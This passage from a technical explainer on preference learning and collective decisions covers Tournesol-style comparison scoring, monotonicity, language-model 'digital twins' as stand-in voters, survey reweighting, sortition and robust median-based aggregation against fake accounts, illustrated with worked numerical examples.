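One more ingredient is necessary. The expected judgement never quite reaches 1, so a slider at the very end would push the two scores apart forever. Fageot and colleagues therefore assume in advance that scores follow a normal distribution around 0. This *Gaussian prior* adds a penalty for large scores, and the total loss for one person becomes

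$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_a \theta_a^2 + \sum_{(a,b,r)} \left[\ln\frac{\sinh\theta_{ab}}{\theta_{ab}} - r\,\theta_{ab}\right],$$

where $\theta_{ab} = \theta_a - \theta_b$ and the second sum runs over her comparisons. The prior weight $\alpha$ is 0.02 on Tournesol. This loss is bowl-shaped in every direction (*strongly convex*), so it has exactly one minimum. A computer can find it quickly from any starting point, and an outsider who repeats the calculation on the same data will get the same scores.

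### One comparison worked through

Suppose a resident has compared only two videos, A and B. The prior treats them alike, so they end up equally far above and below 0, and setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

$$0.01\,\theta + \coth\theta - \frac{1}{\theta} = r.$$

For a maximal judgement, $r = 1$. When $\theta$ is large, $\coth\theta$ is almost exactly 1, so the equation reduces to $0.01\,\theta = 1/\theta$ and the lead is 10. A gets a score of 5 and B gets −5. Tournesol's slider runs from −10 to 10, and dividing its position by 10 gives $r$:

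| Slider position in A's favour | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 10 |

The last notch adds more to A's lead than the first seven together. The prior hardly matters for a half-strength judgement, where the lead would be 1.8 without it, but it determines the size of the lead for a maximal one. The figure of 10 therefore reflects Tournesol's choice of $\alpha$ as much as the resident's opinion. A contributor who habitually uses the ends of the slider will also have far more widely spread scores than one who stays near the middle, and a later stage has to correct for this.

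The scores also combine comparisons. If the resident puts A above B by 5 notches and B above C by 5, A scores about 3.3 higher than C, even though she never compared A with C.

Tournesol's slider has 21 positions, a compromise between precision and ease of use. Fageot and colleagues simulated 500 entities with known scores, compared about a fifth of all possible pairs, and rounded the judgements to different numbers of levels. The error in the recovered scores fell with more levels and approached the error for a continuous slider.

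A slider with ends also limits how much a wrong click can change a person's scores. Fageot and colleagues proved that adding, removing or changing one comparison can move the list of scores by only a bounded distance, a guarantee that models allowing judgements of unlimited size lack. But at Tournesol's settings the proven bound is about 283, while moving the slider from one end to the other in the two-video example shifts the list by only 14, so the bound is too loose to be of much practical use.

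### How certain a score is

A score based on one comparison deserves less confidence than a score based on twenty. In 2021 Tournesol accounted for this using only the number of comparisons. A contributor who had compared a video $R$ times got a weight of $R/(3+R)$ on it, so three comparisons gave half of the maximum influence and nine gave three quarters.

The current method, which Hoang and colleagues describe, measures a score's uncertainty by how far the score can move before it fits the person's judgements clearly worse. It holds her other scores fixed and raises this one until the comparison part of the loss, which excludes the prior, has risen by 1. At that point her judgements are $1/e$, or about 37%, as probable as before. The method then repeats the process, lowering the score instead. If the comparison part of the loss never rises by 1 in one direction, the uncertainty in that direction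 is infinite.

In the half-strength example, A's score could rise by about 4.5 or fall by about 2.6. After the maximal judgement, it could fall by 6.3 or rise without limit, because a slider at the end of its track shows that A is much better but not by how much. Counting comparisons would have given both judgements the same weight. The aggregation stage uses these ranges to give uncertain scores less influence on the result.

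### Monotonicity

If a resident changes a judgement in A's favour, she expects A's score not to go down. *Monotonicity* makes this precise. Take two sets of judgements on the same pairs, $r$ and $r'$. Suppose that $r'_{ab} \geq r_{ab}$ for every video $b$ that she compared with $a$, and that all judgements between other videos are identical. A scoring method is monotone if it always follows that

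$$\theta_a(r') \geq \theta_a(r).$$

Fageot and colleagues proved this for every root law combined with a Gaussian prior, and showed that A's score strictly rises if at least one judgement about it improves. Their proof uses matrix algebra, but it has a physical equivalent in which the scores are points on a vertical line. Each comparison is a spring joining two points, and the prior joins each point to 0 with a weak spring. Moving the slider towards A pushes A up and B down with equal force.

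A could fail to rise only if B pulled it down. In a network of springs, a push on B moves A exactly as far as an equal push on A would move B. But a push on A always moves A further than it moves B, because the springs to 0 hold B back. The upward push on A therefore moves A more than the downward push on B does, so A rises.

This covers changes to an existing judgement, but a new comparison can lower A's score even if it favours A. Suppose A already leads B by 6, so the model predicts a judgement of about 8 on the slider, and the resident gives A only 5. A's score falls, which is reasonable because her judgement shows that the gap is smaller than it seemed. A maximal judgement in A's favour always raises A's score.

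Monotonicity means that a resident can never help a video by pretending to like it less, and that exaggerating always helps. The table shows that exaggerating helps most at the end of the slider.

The property is easy to lose. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of the language model Llama on pairs of answers in which one was preferable. After a training step, the preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose. The researchers proved a weaker guarantee for a broad class of such training methods. Near a well-defined minimum, giving slightly more weight to an unequivocal preference never narrows the preferred answer's lead. Both scores may still fall, provided the rejected answer's score falls at least as far.

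A language model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so adjusting one score changes others. Tournesol's model avoids this by giving each video a separate score, but it can't score videos that a person hasn't judged. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity* (2025) addresses this limitation.

### Using ratings and comparisons together

In February 2026, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues proposed SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings), which lets a site collect both. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary video. If a resident gives video $a$ a rating of $t$, the loss gains the term

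$$\Phi(\theta_a - \theta_0) - t\,(\theta_a - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the score of the imaginary video and $\Phi(\theta)$ is $\ln(\sinh\theta/\theta)$ in the uniform case. The site does not choose $\theta_0$ in advance. The fit estimates it along with the other scores, and it becomes the dividing line between favourable and unfavourable ratings.

SCoRa keeps the main guarantees of the comparison model. The loss has a unique minimum, and one more rating or comparison has a bounded effect if both scales are bounded. Monotonicity is guaranteed only pairwise, so making a comparison more favourable to A never reduces A's lead over B, and raising A's rating never reduces its lead over the imaginary video.

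Fageot and colleagues tested it only in simulation, with 100 entities whose true scores they knew and a fixed amount of effort for the simulated user. In the first test, ratings and comparisons took the same effort, and the entities to judge were chosen at random. Mixing the two did not help, and comparisons alone did very slightly better. Fitting with the wrong root law barely affected the results, which is reassuring given how implausible the uniform law is.

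The second test was more like a recommendation site. A few entities were far better than the rest, and each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. The accuracy measure gave exponentially more weight to entities with high true scores. The simulated user spent part of the budget on ratings, and the program then favoured pairs of highly rated entities for comparison. Combining ratings and comparisons was more accurate by this measure than using either alone.

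In the most favourable case, the entities also fell into five known groups. The weighted correlation between estimated and true scores rose from about 0.6 with ratings or comparisons alone to over 0.9 with both, and the result was similar whether comparisons took up 10% or 90% of the budget. Ratings quickly identify the good entities but distinguish poorly between them, because they measure every entity against the same dividing line. A few comparisons among the best entities then rank them.

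That case exaggerates what a site could expect. It had a budget of 100,000 for one user, enough for a thousand ratings of every entity, each with an independent error. Fageot and colleagues concede that nobody would rate the same item independently several times. The mix also did better with budgets of 500 to 1,500, but the gains were smaller. Still, the procedure would suit the broadcaster. Residents could rate each video with one click after watching it, and the site could ask them to compare only the videos they liked.

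### When people do not fit the model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's choices are highly consistent. If a resident chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, the model implies that she chooses A over C with odds of 9 to 1. Real people may not be this consistent. For example, she might prefer a hospital documentary to a football film because it matters more, the football film to a history programme because it is more fun, and the history programme to the hospital documentary because hospitals upset her.

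Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what happens when the assumption fails. Let $q_{ab}$ be the true probability of choosing $a$ over $b$, let $p_{ab}$ be the probability under the fitted model, and let $w_{ab}$ be the share of comparisons that involve that pair. With unlimited data, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\left[q_{ab}\ln\frac{q_{ab}}{p_{ab}} + (1-q_{ab})\ln\frac{1-q_{ab}}{1-p_{ab}}\right],$$

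counting each pair once. The expression in brackets is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. The method therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry model to the truth, and "closest" gives most weight to the pairs that people compare most.

Suppose the resident chooses the documentary over the football film, the football film over the history programme, and the history programme over the documentary, each 75% of the time. If she compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the videos equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If her preferences stay the same but she compares the documentary with the football film ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks the documentary first, the history programme second and the football film last. It then predicts that she will choose the documentary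 over the history programme 61% of the time, although she does so only 25% of the time.

More data can't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues generated artificial comparisons that fitted the model and others that didn't. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the model and 6.6 when they didn't, although the estimated scores were approaching the same target in both cases.

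They also found that scores are easier to learn when entities differ clearly in quality and when comparisons connect them well. If residents compare documentaries only with documentaries and comedies only with comedies, only the prior determines how the two groups rank against each other. In 2021 Tournesol's network of comparisons had a dense centre, but many videos were only weakly linked to most others.

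These results make the choice of pairs a matter of governance as well as statistics, because whoever decides which pairs the site suggests can influence the ranking even if every resident answers honestly. In the graded model, a resident whose three answers form the same circle, each by 5 notches, gives all three videos a score of 0. If the site never asks her about the last pair, the documentary scores 3.3 higher than the history programme, even though she would have preferred the history programme of the two.

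## Generalising to options and people not heard

The scores described so far cover only the videos that a resident has compared. The Gaussian prior gives every other video a score of 0, whether or not she would like it. The scores also cover only the residents who take part, usually a small share of the people affected. Filling either gap requires inferring opinions that people have not stated.

### Scoring a video from its description

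The usual way to score an unjudged video is to describe every video by a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and learn how much weight a person gives each number. WeBuildAI did this with travel time, poverty and its other factors. If $\beta$ is the list of a resident's weights, a video with embedding $x_a$ gets the score $\beta^\top x_a$. Once $\beta$ has been learned from the resident's comparisons, the formula can score any video, including new ones.

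However, such a model can lower a video's score because someone preferred it. Suppose each video is described by its hours of talk and its hours of music. A is a one-hour talk programme, (1,0), B is a two-hour talk programme, (2,0), and C is a one-hour concert, (0,1). Their scores are $\beta_1$, $2\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. If a resident says that A is much better than B, the model has to make A's lead over B, $\beta_1 - 2\beta_1 = -\beta_1$, positive. So $\beta_1$, which is also A's score, has to be negative.

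With Tournesol's prior weight of 0.02 on each part of $\beta$, one maximal judgement moves A from 0 to −7.1 and B to −14.1. C, a concert the resident has never mentioned, stays at 0 and now ranks above A, which she praised. She may dislike talk, but the model cannot represent the view that an hour of it is about right.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives these three embeddings and points out that a user who noticed the effect might want to withdraw her honest answers or start answering tactically. The example also shows that the problem can occur even in a simple model.

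### A linear model that stays monotone

Fageot and colleagues looked for conditions under which a model can score unjudged videos and still be monotone. Their *linear model with diffusion priors* uses an embedding and a *similarity graph*, in which the site's designers link videos that they expect people to value alike. Each link has a weight $w_{ab} \geq 0$. With $\theta_a = \beta^\top x_a$ and a uniform root law, the loss for one person is

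$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_d \beta_d^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a<b} w_{ab}(\theta_a-\theta_b)^2 + \sum_{(a,b,r)}\left[\ln\frac{\sinh\theta_{ab}}{\theta_{ab}} - r\,\theta_{ab}\right].$$

The first term is the prior and the last is the comparison loss from the generalised Bradley-Terry model. The middle term penalises differences between the scores of similar videos. In the picture of scores as points joined by springs, it adds a spring between each pair of similar videos.

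Suppose each video has a separate score, as on Tournesol, and an unjudged video is linked only to video A. If the link's weight equals the prior weight of 0.02, the unjudged video gets half of A's score. If the link's weight is nine times the prior weight, it gets 90%.

The similarity graph never threatens monotonicity, but the embedding can. To test an embedding, put the products $x_a^\top x_b$ for all pairs of videos in a matrix $X$. The embedding is a *diffusion embedding* if, for every $\lambda > 0$, the inverse of $X + \lambda I$ has two properties:

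- no entry off the diagonal is positive;
- each diagonal entry is larger than the combined size of the other entries in its row.

Fageot and colleagues proved that the model is monotone for every diffusion embedding, whatever the similarity graph and root law. A matrix with these two properties pulls scores towards one another and towards 0, but never pushes them apart. The researchers compare this to heat. A judgement in favour of A over B pumps heat from B to A, and A cannot end up colder than before, however the heat then spreads.

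The talk programmes fail the test. With only A and B, B's row of the inverse is proportional to $(-2,\; 1+\lambda)$, so its diagonal entry is too small to pass whenever $\lambda \leq 1$.

Grouping videos by channel passes it. Each video's score is then the sum of a channel score and a part of its own,

$$\theta_a = \gamma_{\text{channel}(a)} + s\,u_a,$$

where $s$ sets how much the video's own part matters. The trouble with the talk programmes was that B had twice as much of a feature as A. No video can belong to its channel twice as much as another. If A and B share a channel, the channel score cancels out of the comparison, and only their own parts change. If they don't, a judgement for A raises A's channel and lowers B's.

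For example, suppose $s = 1$, the prior weight is the same, and a resident gives A a maximal judgement over B, which is on another channel. A scores 7.1, B scores −7.1, and every unjudged video on A's channel gets 3.5. This is useful for new videos, but it also gives a publisher with one popular film a head start for anything else it releases. The broadcaster's attacker could also harm a whole series by voting against one episode.

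The guarantee does not extend easily to richer descriptions. Combining two embeddings that each preserve monotonicity can break it, so grouping videos by both channel and topic would need a new check. When Fageot and colleagues generated embeddings at random, monotonicity was much less likely to hold if there were many more entities than features, and most platforms have many more videos than features. Monotonicity was more likely to hold when each video had its own component, as in the channel model.

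In simulations with 20 entities in 10 groups, the channel model needed far fewer comparisons than the ordinary model to reach the same accuracy. In another test, with 25 entities and 500 comparisons, a model that combined random features with a separate part for each entity beat models that used only one of the two. Both tests favoured the new model because the researchers generated the true scores from the same structure that it assumes. The second test also used embeddings with no guarantee of monotonicity. These simulations cannot show how well channels predict real viewers' judgements.

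### The same failure in language models

Language models are even more exposed to this problem because all their scores share parameters. The six Llama models in which preferred answers sometimes lost ground came in three sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, each in a basic version and one already trained to follow instructions. Bareilles and colleagues trained them with *direct preference optimisation*, a common method that applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the model's own probabilities. The basic versions satisfied monotonicity more often, though not reliably.

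The cause is easiest to see in a single training step. Let $g_y$ be the direction in which a change of parameters raises the preferred answer's score fastest, and $g_z$ the same for the rejected answer. The step moves the parameters along $g_y - g_z$, so for a small step the preferred answer's score changes in proportion to

$$g_y \cdot (g_y - g_z) = |g_y|^2 - g_y \cdot g_z.$$

This is negative if the two directions are similar and $g_z$ is sufficiently longer. In the linear example, the directions are the embeddings, and the result is 1 − 2 = −1. The preferred answer's *lead*, by contrast, changes in proportion to $|g_y - g_z|^2$, which is never negative.

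Bareilles and colleagues' weaker guarantee, *local pairwise monotonicity*, likewise covers only the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, so a third answer may gain on both. Some training methods lack even this guarantee. One pulls every lead towards 1, so repeating a preference can shrink a lead that is already above 1.

Protecting the preferred answer's own score would require a condition on every pair of possible answers, and Bareilles and colleagues consider that condition highly unlikely to hold in a language model. A guarantee that protects only the preferred answer's lead over the other is also not much use to a site that promotes its ten best videos, because a resident who truthfully put A above B could push both off the front page.

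### Voting through learned models of people

Both methods extend one person's scores to more entities. *Virtual democracy*, the approach that WeBuildAI took, also uses the predictions as votes. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on the true ones.

Their theory needs a model of the prediction errors. Each voter has a true ranking, and the probability of a given predicted ranking is proportional to

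$$\varphi^{\,d}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1,$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. This is the *Mallows model*. It makes large errors rarer than small ones. If $\varphi = 1/9$, the prediction gets two neighbouring options in the right order 90% of the time, and with three options it puts the top one above the bottom one 98% of the time.

Suppose 1,000 residents rank three programmes:

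- 520 rank the documentary first, the football film second and the history programme third.
- 480 rank the football film first, the history programme second and the documentary third.

The documentary beats each of the others by 520 to 480, so any rule that follows pairwise majorities puts it first. If predictions replace the residents' actual rankings, the documentary loses to the football film by about 478 to 522. The larger group ranks the two next to each other, and the predictions reverse their order for about 52 people. The smaller group ranks them at opposite ends, so the predictions reverse their order for only about 10.

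Under WeBuildAI's Borda rule, which gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the football film gets 1,480 points on the true rankings, the documentary 1,040 and the history programme 480. On the predicted rankings they get about 1,422, 1,035 and 543, so the order is the same.

Kahng and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also constructed cases like the one above for any rule that follows pairwise majorities. In these cases, the true majorities are large, but the predictions still very probably reverse the result. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Borda's errors quickly became rare as the gap between two options widened.

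This makes Borda a good choice for combining predictions, but not necessarily a better voting rule. In the example, most residents prefer the documentary to the football film, yet Borda ranks the documentary second even with perfect information. The theorem shows only that Borda gives the same answer from predictions as it would with perfect information.

It also assumes that errors are independent across voters and equally common for each. Kahng and colleagues say the food-donation models get about 90% of pairs right, but in WeBuildAI's checks accuracy varied widely between participants. If one model is used for everyone, its errors may also lean in the same direction, and adding voters would not cancel them out.

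### Language models standing in for individuals

WeBuildAI's models needed dozens of answers about similar cases from each person. Given an interview, a questionnaire or just someone's age and income, a language model can attempt to predict their answers on any subject. Researchers often call a simulated stand-in of this kind a *digital twin*.

Some results are encouraging. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used volunteers' choices between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the two main candidates' programmes. Six fairly small or old language models, trained on these choices, predicted new ones more accurately than a rule that assumed people always back their own side's proposals. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites accuracies of 0.83 for *twins* built from an interview alone and 0.86 with survey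 answers added, against 0.74 for those built from demographic facts. These figures are normalised by dividing the twin's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers.

A larger test was much less favourable. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with the twin's. Their accuracy measure is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The table also gives the average correlation across people, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people.

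| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A model given no information about a person was almost as accurate as one given 500 of their answers, because it gave typical answers, which are seldom far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a low average error does not show that a model represents a particular individual well. The extra answers did help to tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 is still weak.

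The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. They were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views, and their answers correlated less with people's on political questions. They also accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they represented, which is a problem for a system meant to govern algorithms. On average, the twins' mean answer was about as far from the true mean as the mean of ten randomly chosen people would be, and adding more twins would not reduce that error.

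Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. Much stronger models have appeared since, but none of the others Peng and colleagues tried, including the newer Gemini 3 Pro, did better overall. Better prompts may not be a simple fix. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that prompts which improve predictions for individuals can make the overall distribution of answers less accurate. It also found that errors can concentrate in a politically relevant subgroup, and that the groups hardest to simulate differ from study to study. A site would therefore have to check each model on its own questions and residents.

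### From predicted votes to a collective result

An accurate model can still predict the wrong outcome. Suppose 550 of 1,000 residents support a proposal and a model predicts 900 of their votes correctly. If all 100 errors count supporters as opponents, the proposal loses the predicted vote 450 to 550.

Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, measured such distortions on three consultation platforms, Polis, Remesh and Make.org. People there vote on statements other participants have written, and nobody can read them all. The platforms already fill in missing votes in various ways. Polis, for example, replaces them with each statement's average vote before sorting participants into opinion groups.

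The researchers hid some real votes, predicted them by several methods and compared the results. The most accurate method ranked only fifth or sixth on their measures of how well the predictions preserved the overall pattern. For each statement, they also identified the social or political group whose approval rate the predictions changed most. Even the best method changed that group's rate by about 22 percentage points on average. With more votes per person, the methods were more accurate and distorted group approval rates less, but the statements' overall approval rates came no closer to the observed ones.

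That last measure should not count too heavily against the predictions, because the people who vote on a statement may be unrepresentative. The distortion within groups is a more serious problem, because it could make a statement look like common ground when one group rejects it. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is good enough for democratic use.

The voting rule also matters here. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used language models to imitate voters in US presidential elections and in a participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose projects for the town to fund. The models' choices matched those of individual voters 84.5% of the time in the two-way elections, but only about 28% of the time in a trial survey on the budget and 6% in the actual budget vote.

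The collective results were much closer to the human ones. Under two proportional rules, about 70% of the outcome matched the human result on average. This was considerably more than under the usual "greedy" rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. One of the proportional rules, the *method of equal shares*, gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only from its supporters' parts. Proportional rules tend to pick many cheap projects, which makes a match easier, but most of their advantage remained when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners.

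They also found that stand-ins did more to restore the full-turnout result when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced voters at random. This is the best argument for using stand-ins. But even if the voting rule limits the effect of wrong votes on the result, those votes still misrepresent individuals, and in Aarau nearly everyone's vote was wrong.

### A prediction is not consent

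One objection would apply even if the predictions were perfect. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that AI-generated accounts of what people want should inform public decisions but never bind them. A voter knows how her ballot counts and that everyone else's counts the same, but she cannot check how a language model turned her background into a vote, so she cannot give informed consent to the result. She also cannot hold the model responsible for a mistake, as she could an elected representative.

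A defender of stand-ins can reply that an absent resident has not agreed to have no influence either. Letting young people with fast internet connections decide everything is also a choice to leave the others out. This is a fair objection to treating a low turnout as the voice of the region. But anyone can see when a resident has not voted, whereas a predicted vote lets the broadcaster claim her support for something she may never have heard of. Whoever picks the model and writes the prompt can also influence how she is predicted to vote.

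The case is different for a resident who takes part and lets a model extend her comparisons to videos she hasn't seen, because she can inspect the predictions, correct them or turn them off. For everyone else, the broadcaster could use predictions to decide whom to invite and which videos to ask about, then wait for people's own answers.

### Reweighting the people who take part

Pollsters have a simpler method for absent people. They give more weight to participants from under-represented groups. Suppose half the region's residents are under 50, but only 20 of the 100 people who judge the documentary are older than that:

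| Age | Share of residents | Participants | In favour | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 80 | 56 (70%) | 0.625 |
| 50 and over | 50% | 20 | 6 (30%) | 2.5 |

Without weights, 62% of participants favour promoting the documentary. Weighting each group by its share of residents divided by its share of participants lowers support to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%.

Reweighting corrects for the number of older participants, but assumes that they resemble the older people who stayed away. Those who use the site may be healthier, richer or keener on television than those who don't. Suppose the participants are a tiny share of the region and the younger ones are typical of their age group. If only 10% of absent older people favour the documentary, true support is 40%, so reweighting has helped but not enough. If 60% of them favour it, true support is 65%, and the unweighted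 figure was closer than the reweighted one.

In general, if group $g$ makes up a share $P_g$ of residents and a fraction $r_g$ of its members take part, the error after reweighting is

$$\sum_g P_g\,(1-r_g)\,(\text{participants' average}_g - \text{absentees' average}_g).$$

More participants reduce the error only if they raise $r_g$ substantially or bring the two averages closer together. Dividing people into finer groups, for example by education and district as well as age, may bring the averages closer, but it leaves fewer people in each group and requires the site to collect more personal data.

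Weighting makes the average less precise. Because 20 people now carry half the total weight, the weighted average is about as precise as one from 64 equally weighted participants. An older resident's vote also counts four times as much as a younger one's, so the attacker has an obvious reason to register his fake accounts as older residents. A site that reweights therefore needs evidence of age or address as well as proof of personhood.

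### Choosing people by lot

The broadcaster could invite residents drawn at random from a register to judge its videos, rather than relying on whoever turns up. Citizens' assemblies recruit in a similar way, then balance the group by age, sex and other characteristics. The attacker's thousand accounts would be useless, because the broadcaster would draw names from the register, not from the site's list of accounts.

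Most people decline the invitation. Revel and Pénigaud put typical acceptance rates at 8% to 13%, so filling 100 places takes about 770 to 1,250 invitations. The formula above still applies, with $r_g$ at about 0.1, and balancing the group by age cannot correct for differences between the older people who accept and those who refuse. But the organisers know whom they invited, so they can visit people who didn't reply and ask some of those who refuse a few short questions to see how they differ from those who accept. They can also pay participants or arrange childcare.

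A lottery also excludes nearly everyone. If a region of 500,000 people seats a new panel of 100 every year, a resident has less than a 2% chance of serving over eighty years. A small panel also can't judge thousands of videos. The broadcaster would do better to keep its site open to all and ask a random panel to judge a few dozen of the same videos. A large gap between the panel's scores and the site's would suggest that the site's regular participants don't represent the region.

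Learned models may be most useful when combined with such a panel. In the Brazilian data, Gudiño-Rosero found that a random sample of people gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences when a language model predicted the choices they hadn't made. The broadcaster could extend its panel's judgements to more of the catalogue in the same way, with the members' permission.

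## Limiting one voter's influence on the result

The broadcaster must now combine residents' scores and voting rights into one score per video. *Robust aggregation* means doing this so that malicious scores have a bounded effect. Some researchers call this secure aggregation, but others use that name for adding up encrypted ballots.

### Why the mean and the median fail

Suppose fifty residents give the documentary a score of 1, and the attacker has a single account with the same voting right as each of them. If the broadcaster takes the mean, he can bring it down to −1 by reporting −101, because (50 − 101)/51 = −1. In general, if the other $n$ scores are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and he wants the mean to be $T$, he reports

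$$(n+1)\,T - \sum_i x_i.$$

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) shows that anyone with a voting right above zero can shift the result this way, although a voter with a smaller voting right has to misreport their preferences by more.

The broadcaster could refuse scores outside a set range, but the range has to be wide enough for honest opinions. On Tournesol, Hoang and colleagues found many scores more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, even after the platform had put them on a common scale. A limit also gives little protection to a video that only the attacker has judged, because the attacker can then set the mean anywhere within the range.

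The median resists the first attack well. With fifty residents voting 1, the attacker's −101 has no more effect than −2 would, and the median stays at 1. To move the median, he would need about as many accounts as there are residents. But if an item has only one voter, that voter sets the score under either rule, and Hoang points out that most items on the web have no reviews at all.

Even in a large crowd, one voter can also change the median a lot. Suppose 500 residents give a video 0 and 500 give it 10. Any number from 0 to 10 is then a median, and Allouah and colleagues choose the one closest to zero, which is 0. If one more person gives the video 10, the median jumps to 10. The median would jump the full distance between the two camps however far apart they were, so there is no fixed limit on one person's effect.

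### Lipschitz resilience

Allouah and colleagues therefore ask for a direct limit on each person's effect. Let $\rho(w)$ be a video's combined score when participants have voting rights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and their own scores stay fixed. The rule is *L-Lipschitz resilient* if, for any two sets of voting rights $w$ and $w'$,

$$|\rho(w) - \rho(w')| \leq L \sum_n |w_n - w'_n|.$$

Removing a participant with a voting right of 1 then changes the result by at most $L$, and removing a group with a total voting right of $F$ changes it by at most $FL$. If such a participant changes her score, the result can move by up to $2L$, because this is equivalent to removing one voter and adding another.

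Robust statistics usually offers a different guarantee, tolerance of a malicious minority. As long as honest people hold most of the voting right on a video, the median stays within the range of their scores, whatever the others report. This guarantee disappears once attackers hold the majority, and on an obscure video a single account can be enough. Lipschitz resilience doesn't need an honest majority, but its limit grows with the size of the attack. With $L = 0.1$, a thousand fully trusted accounts could move a score by 100 without violating the guarantee, which makes it of little use against an attack that large. A good rule should be Lipschitz resilient on obscure videos and tolerate a malicious minority on popular ones.

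### A median with a spring

The median is the number $m$ that minimises the total distance to everyone's scores, $\sum_n w_n|m - x_n|$. Allouah and colleagues add one term to this loss:

$$\frac{m^2}{2L} + \sum_n w_n\,|m - x_n|.$$

The value of $m$ that minimises it is the *quadratically regularised median*. To find it, look at the slope of each part. The first term has a slope of $m/L$. A participant whose score is below $m$ contributes $+w_n$, and one whose score is above $m$ contributes $-w_n$. The total is zero when

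$$m = L\,(W_{\text{above}} - W_{\text{below}}),$$

where $W_{\text{above}}$ and $W_{\text{below}}$ are the total voting rights of the participants on each side.

These slopes behave like forces. A spring pulls the result back towards 0 with a force that grows as it stretches. Each participant pulls the result towards her own score with a force equal to her voting right, however far away the result is. Hoang calls this principle "one person, one unit force". The mean lacks this property because it minimises squared distances, so a participant's pull grows with her distance from the result. Under the mean, the attacker's −101 pulls about a hundred times as hard as a moderate objection.

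With $L = 0.1$, Tournesol's setting, a single fully trusted participant who gives a video a score of 5 stretches the spring only to 0.1:

| Participants who all give a score of 5 | Regularised median |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 5 |
| 200 | 5 |

The mean and the ordinary median would be 5 in every row. Beyond fifty participants the regularised median stops rising, because no participant pulls it past their own score. Once it reaches that score, they pull only hard enough to keep it there.

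The next table applies all three rules to the documentary, using the voting rights that Tournesol's trust rules give each side. The residents score it 1 and the attacker's 1,001 accounts score it −1.

| Residents' total voting right | Attacker's total voting right | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.2 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.02 |
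| 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.18 |

In the first row, the spring and the attacker together pull down with a force of 17, but the residents can pull up with 50, so the attacker has no effect. In the third row, a tiny advantage gives him complete control of the median but moves the regularised median only just below zero. The two residents alone would have brought the regularised median to 0.2, so his 2.2 units moved it by 0.22, which is exactly the limit.

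With many voters, the spring has little effect. If participants have a total voting right of 1,000 and the result is about 1, the spring balances 10 units of force, so about 49.5% of the voting right lies below the result instead of 50%. The spring still removes the jump between the two camps. With 500 people at 0 and 500 at 10, each additional person at 10 raises the result by 0.1, so it takes a hundred more people to move the result from 0 to 10.

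Tournesol adjusts the pull for uncertain scores. If a participant's score is a distance $d$ from the result and has an uncertainty of $\Delta$ on that side, she pulls with a force of

$$w\,\frac{d}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + d^2}}.$$

A voter uses 71% of her voting right when $d = \Delta$ and 95% when $d = 3\Delta$. The resident who made only one comparison, with the slider at the very end, gave video A a score of 5 that could plausibly be 6.3 lower. Before any rescaling, she would pull with a force of only about 0.62 and raise A to 0.06.

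### Why the bound holds

Everyone's scores stay fixed while the voting rights change from $w_n$ to $w'_n$, a total change of $D = \sum_n |w_n - w'_n|$. The proof uses the slope of the loss.

1. Each participant contributes a slope between $-w_n$ and $w_n$. The change in voting rights therefore changes the total slope by at most $D$ at any point.
2. At the old result the old slope is zero, so the new slope there lies between $-D$ and $D$.
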